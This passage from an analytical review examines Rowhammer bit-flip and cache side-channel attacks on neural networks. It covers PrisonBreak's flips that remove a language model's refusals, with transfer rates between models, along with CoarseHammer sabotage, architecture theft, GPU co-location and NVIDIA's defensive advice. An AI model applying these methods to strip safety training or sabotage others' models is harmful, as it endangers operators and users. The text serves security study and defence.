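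These results are only partly reassuring. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards, and suggest that the cards may either be immune or have refresh defences that require a more sophisticated attack. The second explanation is plausible, given how quickly the A6000 went from two flips per bank to 14,000. In *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023), Olgun and colleagues had also reported causing flips in an HBM chip outside a GPU. The A100 uses the same basic kind of ECC as the A6000, so triple flips could get past it too if anyone managed to cause them.

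There is even less evidence about GDDR7, the newest graphics memory. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips there either, but Lin and colleagues list no card with GDDR7 and leave attacks on it to future work. They expect its additional on-chip error correction to remain vulnerable to several flips at once.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, summarises it for the people who run its machines. NVIDIA now recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, and using data-centre products where security matters most. OSG adds that neither ECC alone nor a driver update will fully solve the problem. NVIDIA also tells operators to watch for memory errors, which should help because an attacker would normally cause hundreds of errors that ECC can repair for every one it can't. Lin and colleagues agree that a sudden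 rise in errors could reveal an attack, but warn that NVIDIA's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

All this holds only if operators follow the advice. The provider that rented three of the cards to Lin and colleagues had ECC turned off, so at least one cloud service met a condition that the attack in *PrisonBreak* requires.

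## Whether attackers can share the machine and know the model

In every Rowhammer attack described so far, the attacker's program is already running on the victim's hardware, and in most, the attacker also has a copy of the victim's model. Hong argues that cloud computing lets attackers share the victim's machine, and that published models often give them the copy they need.

### Getting onto the same host

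Hong and colleagues' 2019 scenario has a company running its classifier in a virtual machine or container in the cloud, and an attacker running another on the same physical host. The blind attacker needs no further access. The surgical attacker also relies on deduplication, the merging of identical memory pages. If the attacker loads a copy of the victim's parameters, flipping a bit in the attacker's page also flips it in the victim's. The host would separate the pages again after an ordinary write, but it doesn't detect a Rowhammer flip.

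This version of the surgical attack therefore depends on the provider merging identical memory pages between customers. If the provider doesn't, the attacker has to find another way to move the model onto a weak cell. Merging also doesn't help against a secret model, because the attacker can't supply an identical page.

*How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* argues that getting onto the right host "does not require sophisticated techniques", citing five studies from 2005 to 2015. The newest was five years old when the paper came out, so the studies are weak evidence about how providers place customers now.

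There is newer evidence that customers of real clouds can attack one another, though not by flipping bits. Spectre and similar attacks leak data through instructions that a processor runs ahead of time and then discards. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues write that because nobody had reported a realistic attack of this kind on a real cloud, people assumed such attacks were impractical in noisy conditions. They used old vulnerabilities to leak data from public clouds. This supports Hong's general case that sharing a host is dangerous, but an attacker who can read memory can't necessarily change it.

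### Sharing a GPU

The GPU attack in *PrisonBreak* depends on more of the operator's choices. Several customers must take turns on one GPU while their data stays in its memory, so that the attacker and victim share that memory. The GPU must also use the RAPIDS memory manager, which hands out the most recently freed block first and so lets the attacker influence where the model is stored. The GPU must also swap idle data out to the main computer, because the attack relied on this to reuse its two weak cells.

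The team defends these assumptions by pointing out that NVIDIA supports time-sharing and that swapping makes better use of expensive hardware. Both points explain why an operator might choose this arrangement, but not how often operators put strangers on the same GPU. A company could also use these features to divide a GPU among its own staff.

Weak cells are in different places on different cards, so the attacker also has to test a card, search the model for bits that match its weak cells, and later run beside the victim on that same card. The search alone took about nine days on one GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters, in the version that let the attacker flip any bit. If a provider assigns customers whichever GPU is free, the attacker may never be assigned the tested card again.

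### Published models and their relatives

Sadi and colleagues objected that bit-flip attacks require too much knowledge of the victim's model. According to *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025), attackers would lack this knowledge because privacy rules often keep the training data out of reach and organisations guard the parameters as property, since training a large model can cost millions of dollars in computation.

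Knowing the model matters less to an attacker who only wants to ruin a floating-point model. Hong and colleagues estimated that a surgical attacker with no knowledge of VGG16 could seriously reduce its accuracy 42% of the time by flipping the top exponent bit of any parameter. Knowledge matters much more for attacks on quantized models, and for attacks that change one behaviour and leave the rest intact.

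Hong's simplest reply is that many services run open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *PrisonBreak* justifies its white-box attacker this way. But operators often fine-tune an open model on their own data, which changes its parameters, so the reply covers those services only if bit flips chosen on the public version also work on the modified one.

Hong and colleagues had tested a case favourable to attackers in 2019. Developers often take a public "teacher" network, freeze its early layers and train only the rest for a new task. The team made such "student" networks from VGG16 and ResNet50 to recognise traffic signs and flowers. They froze the first ten layers, then corrupted 1,000 parameters in each layer. Every vulnerable parameter in the frozen layers was vulnerable in both teacher and student, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers. The frozen layers are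 also identical in memory, so a host that merges identical memory pages would merge them.

Language models are a harder test, because developers usually retrain all the layers and the attacker wants a specific change in behaviour. The *PrisonBreak* team used one model to choose the bits, then flipped the same bits in another. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the second model answered before and after the attack.

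| Bits chosen on | Flipped in | Before attack | Transferred flips | Flips chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B before its final training stage | Tulu3-8B | 8.2% | 70.4% | 86.8% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 49.1% | 86.8% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 18.2% | 19.5% | about 90% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | 13.8% | 16.4% | 93.1% |

In each of the first two pairs, the models share an architecture and original training, and the attack transfers well. The transferred flips had almost no effect between the two Vicuna models, which have the same architecture but different original training, or between the Qwen2 models, which differ in size. In both cases, the target had answered nearly as many harmful prompts before the attack as after it.

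*PrisonBreak* concludes from these tests that attackers don't strictly need the victim's parameters. That is true if the victim is closely related to a public model, but not if a company trained its model from scratch and keeps it secret. The transfer tests also let the attacker flip any bit, whereas the attack on the real GPU used the victim's exact parameters to find changes that two weak cells could make. The team didn't test an attacker who lacked the exact parameters and was also limited to the bits that weak cells could flip.

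### What the cache reveals

The cache attacks are Hong's third reply. TensorFlow, PyTorch and similar frameworks have separate functions for different kinds of layer, so the sequence of calls a model makes is nearly a list of its layers. The frameworks' code is public, so the attacker can find out which functions to watch for.

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, monitored ten functions in TensorFlow. The attacker and the victim were ordinary programs that ran under one operating system and shared the same copy of TensorFlow. From a single prediction, the team counted the 62 components of VGG19 with about one to three errors, and the 173 in ResNet50 with about two to three. They also used such counts to train decision trees to distinguish 13 well-known networks. The 100% accuracy reported in the paper is for the best tree, and the average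 was 90%.

An attacker who recognises a standard network may also be able to get most of its parameters. If the operator started from a public model and retrained only the last few layers, the attacker can get the other layers by downloading the original. If the attacker watches the training, the cache trace can also show which layers the operator left frozen.

If a model's parameters are secret, the method recovers only its architecture. When Hong and colleagues varied the parameters and inputs, the framework went through the same steps, so the trace contained nothing about their values. They suggested that this limits all cache attacks that watch a program's instructions, and that recovering the parameters would amount to reading the victim's memory at will. *Rain* makes such memory reading less far-fetched than it was in 2018, although a large model has billions of parameters to read.

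Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, developed a similar attack at about the same time. They inferred the architecture from calls to the matrix multiplication routine, since layer sizes determine how many calls the model makes. Hong and colleagues replied that this works only when the main processor does the multiplication, and that it reveals little about other kinds of layer. In their own attack, they monitor higher-level functions that a model calls even when a GPU does the arithmetic.

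The main criticism of the 2018 method came two years later from Hong's own team. *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* calls it unrealistic to assume that the attacker already knows which family a network belongs to, such as ResNets. An attacker who needs that information can recognise variants of known designs but can't steal new designs, which are the most valuable targets.

The 2020 method also uses the time each operation takes. It lists every way to connect the observed operations into a valid neural network, then rejects the candidates whose layer sizes don't fit together or match the timings. This left only the exact architecture out of 20 candidates for MalConv, which detects malicious software, and out of 180,224 for ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier designed by an automated search.

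The attacker still needed some prior knowledge. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, the team assumed that the attacker knew which kinds of layer the automated search could use and that it repeated blocks of at most nine operations. They compared the 12 processor hours their reconstruction took with 40,000 GPU hours for an architecture search from scratch. That comparison overstates the savings, because the 40,000 hours include finding an earlier design as a starting point, while the ProxylessNAS search itself reportedly took 200 GPU hours.

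Both results come from one laboratory computer, and the method requires the attacker and victim to share memory containing the framework's code. Sharing that memory between virtual machines again depends on the host merging identical pages. The reconstruction of ProxylessNAS-CPU also relied partly on counting matrix multiplications, which the 2018 study had said doesn't generalise beyond the main processor. The 2020 paper says the cache still reveals the same computations when the victim uses a GPU, but its two reconstructions don't establish how well the method would recover the layer sizes of a large language model running on a GPU.

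Operators can make the trace much harder to read. In 2018, Hong and colleagues ran a tiny decoy network beside ResNet50, which raised the attacker's errors from about 3 to between 1,282 and 2,211. Predictions took 33% to 47% longer, a large slowdown for a busy service. The 2020 paper adds that an attacker who watches many predictions could filter out a decoy that runs in parallel.

Researchers have since found many other leaks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, cites Hong's 2018 study alongside attacks that use power consumption, timing and machines with several GPUs. An attacker may not need a side channel to identify a language model. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that identifies one from its answers to ordinary queries.

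### Attacks that need only the architecture

Knowing a model's architecture used to help little with bit-flip attacks, because the attacker still needed the parameters to decide which bits to change. Two newer attacks are designed to work without the parameters.

The attacker in *Invisible Hands* takes a public language model with the same architecture as the victim and looks for the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it. Within that layer, the attacker ranks parameters by their size times the strength of the signal they receive, and flips the highest bit of the highest-ranked ones. At most 16 flips stopped 8-bit models from producing coherent text. For the four 4-bit models tested, it took between 1 and 24.

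Almalky and colleagues conclude that the weak points come from the architecture and stay the same when an operator trains the model further, but their tests don't establish this. They chose the bits on public models and flipped them in the same models, changing only the tasks used to measure the damage. *PrisonBreak* did test transfer between models with different parameters, and its results suggest caution, although ruining a model may transfer more easily than removing its refusals. *Invisible Hands* also reports no test with Rowhammer, and its attacker still has to flip exact bits.

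The paper also assumes that architectures are public because organisations describe their models in documentation. This is true of open models, but one of the documents it cites, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, doesn't give the number or size of the layers.

CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, doesn't require a similar public model or exact bits. It exploits the values that quantized models keep at higher precision. Image classifiers usually keep their biases, the constants added to each layer's results, as 32-bit integers, and language models keep the parameters that rescale signals between layers in a more precise format. Flipping bit *k* of a 32-bit bias changes its value by *s* × 2^*k*, where *s* is the size of one integer step, so flipping a high bit can make the bias overwhelm the results it is added to.

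These parameters are a small part of the model. In the six image classifiers tested, 8-bit parameters made up 90.3% to 99.8% of the bits, so a random flip nearly always landed where it did little harm. But an attacker who knows the architecture can work out which parts of the model use the wider format without knowing any parameter values. Hong and colleagues left such small parts out of their 2019 surgical attack because the software didn't store them at predictable positions within a memory page.

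Accepting any bit in these pieces makes it much easier to find a suitable weak cell. Suppose each memory cell is flippable with probability *p*, the attacker has tested *m* pages of memory, and each page the attacker wants to corrupt contains *b* useful bits on average. The chance of landing at least one useful flip is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*mb*).

If one bit in 100 million can be flipped and one gigabyte of memory is tested (*m* = 262,144), an attacker who needs one exact bit (*b* = 1) succeeds 0.26% of the time. With about 1,100 useful bits per page, the chance rises to 95%, which is roughly the lowest figure for the six classifiers.

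On simulated memory with that few weak cells, CoarseHammer reduced classifiers to chance accuracy, the score from always guessing the most common class, in up to 84% of runs. Three earlier attacks never reduced accuracy that far, including DeepHammer, which assumes the attacker knows all the parameters. DeepHammer flipped more bits than CoarseHammer, but those flips did less damage. The simulation assumed that every machine has some weak cells. On a machine with none, the attack would fail no matter how little the attacker needed to know about the model.

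The team also ran the attack on a real desktop computer whose memory had a refresh defence. In the median run, all four language models fell to 25% accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test. Four of the five image classifiers ended at or near chance, and the fifth, a ResNet50, fell from 96% to 22%. The attack crashed the victim's program in fewer than 3% of runs on the classifiers and never on the language models.

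This is much stronger evidence than Hong had for his blind attacker, and it covers the quantized models on which that attacker fails. But the CoarseHammer attacker isn't blind, because the attack steers particular parts of the model onto weak cells. Random flips across the whole model were much less effective. After 64 random flips, at most 12.5% of runs on the language models had fallen to chance-level performance. Abumandour and colleagues have shown that an attacker can succeed with far less knowledge than a white-box attacker has and far less precision than a surgical attacker uses.

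They rely on earlier work to learn the victim's architecture, including Hong's 2020 cache attack, which they describe as a way to identify its layers. This is the clearest case of his two lines of research fitting together, because the side channel reveals the architecture that the bit-flip attack requires.

The access requirements are stricter than the knowledge requirements. In the desktop test, the attacker's program ran under the same operating system as the victim, shared a processor core with it and had to be active while the model loaded. Customers in separate virtual machines have separate operating systems, so the method as tested wouldn't work between them. The models were also in main memory, not on a GPU. Operators could block this placement method by making the system reuse freed memory in random order, though this would slow it somewhat. They could also keep different programs'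 data physically apart, which would stop any Rowhammer attack between programs. Citadel, one system that does this, uses 7.2% more memory on average.

### Who would want to do this

Even a possible attack has to offer somebody more than the alternatives. People who want harmful answers, the obvious beneficiaries of *PrisonBreak*, have little reason to use it. To find which bits to flip, the team first collected harmful answers from an open model without safety training. An attacker who can do the same already has a model that gives harmful answers. Someone with an open model's parameters can also edit their own copy to remove its refusals, as another method in the paper's comparison does.

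That leaves attackers who want somebody else's service to misbehave, perhaps to harm its users or embarrass its operator. The small number of flips and the nearly unchanged performance on ordinary tasks help them, because the operator may not notice the attack. They would still have to meet all the conditions on the shared GPU.

CoarseHammer suits an attacker who wants to sabotage a model. An operator would soon notice that the model was guessing at random and reload it, but the attacker can repeat the attack at each load. Across 16,500 loads, Abumandour and colleagues placed every chosen piece of memory where they intended and recovered it afterwards for reuse. To end the attack, the operator would have to find the attacker's program or move the model to another machine.

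Theft is the easiest motive to understand. *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* points out that a good architecture is expensive to find and can be useful for many tasks, even to someone who trains it on different data. Theft is also harder to notice because the victim's model keeps working normally. However, there is no reason to steal an architecture that a company has published, and the two that Hong's team reconstructed were already public.

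Despite these motives, no Rowhammer attack is yet known outside academia, according to *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*. For bit flips, at least, the argument that attackers would use them still rests on what they could gain.
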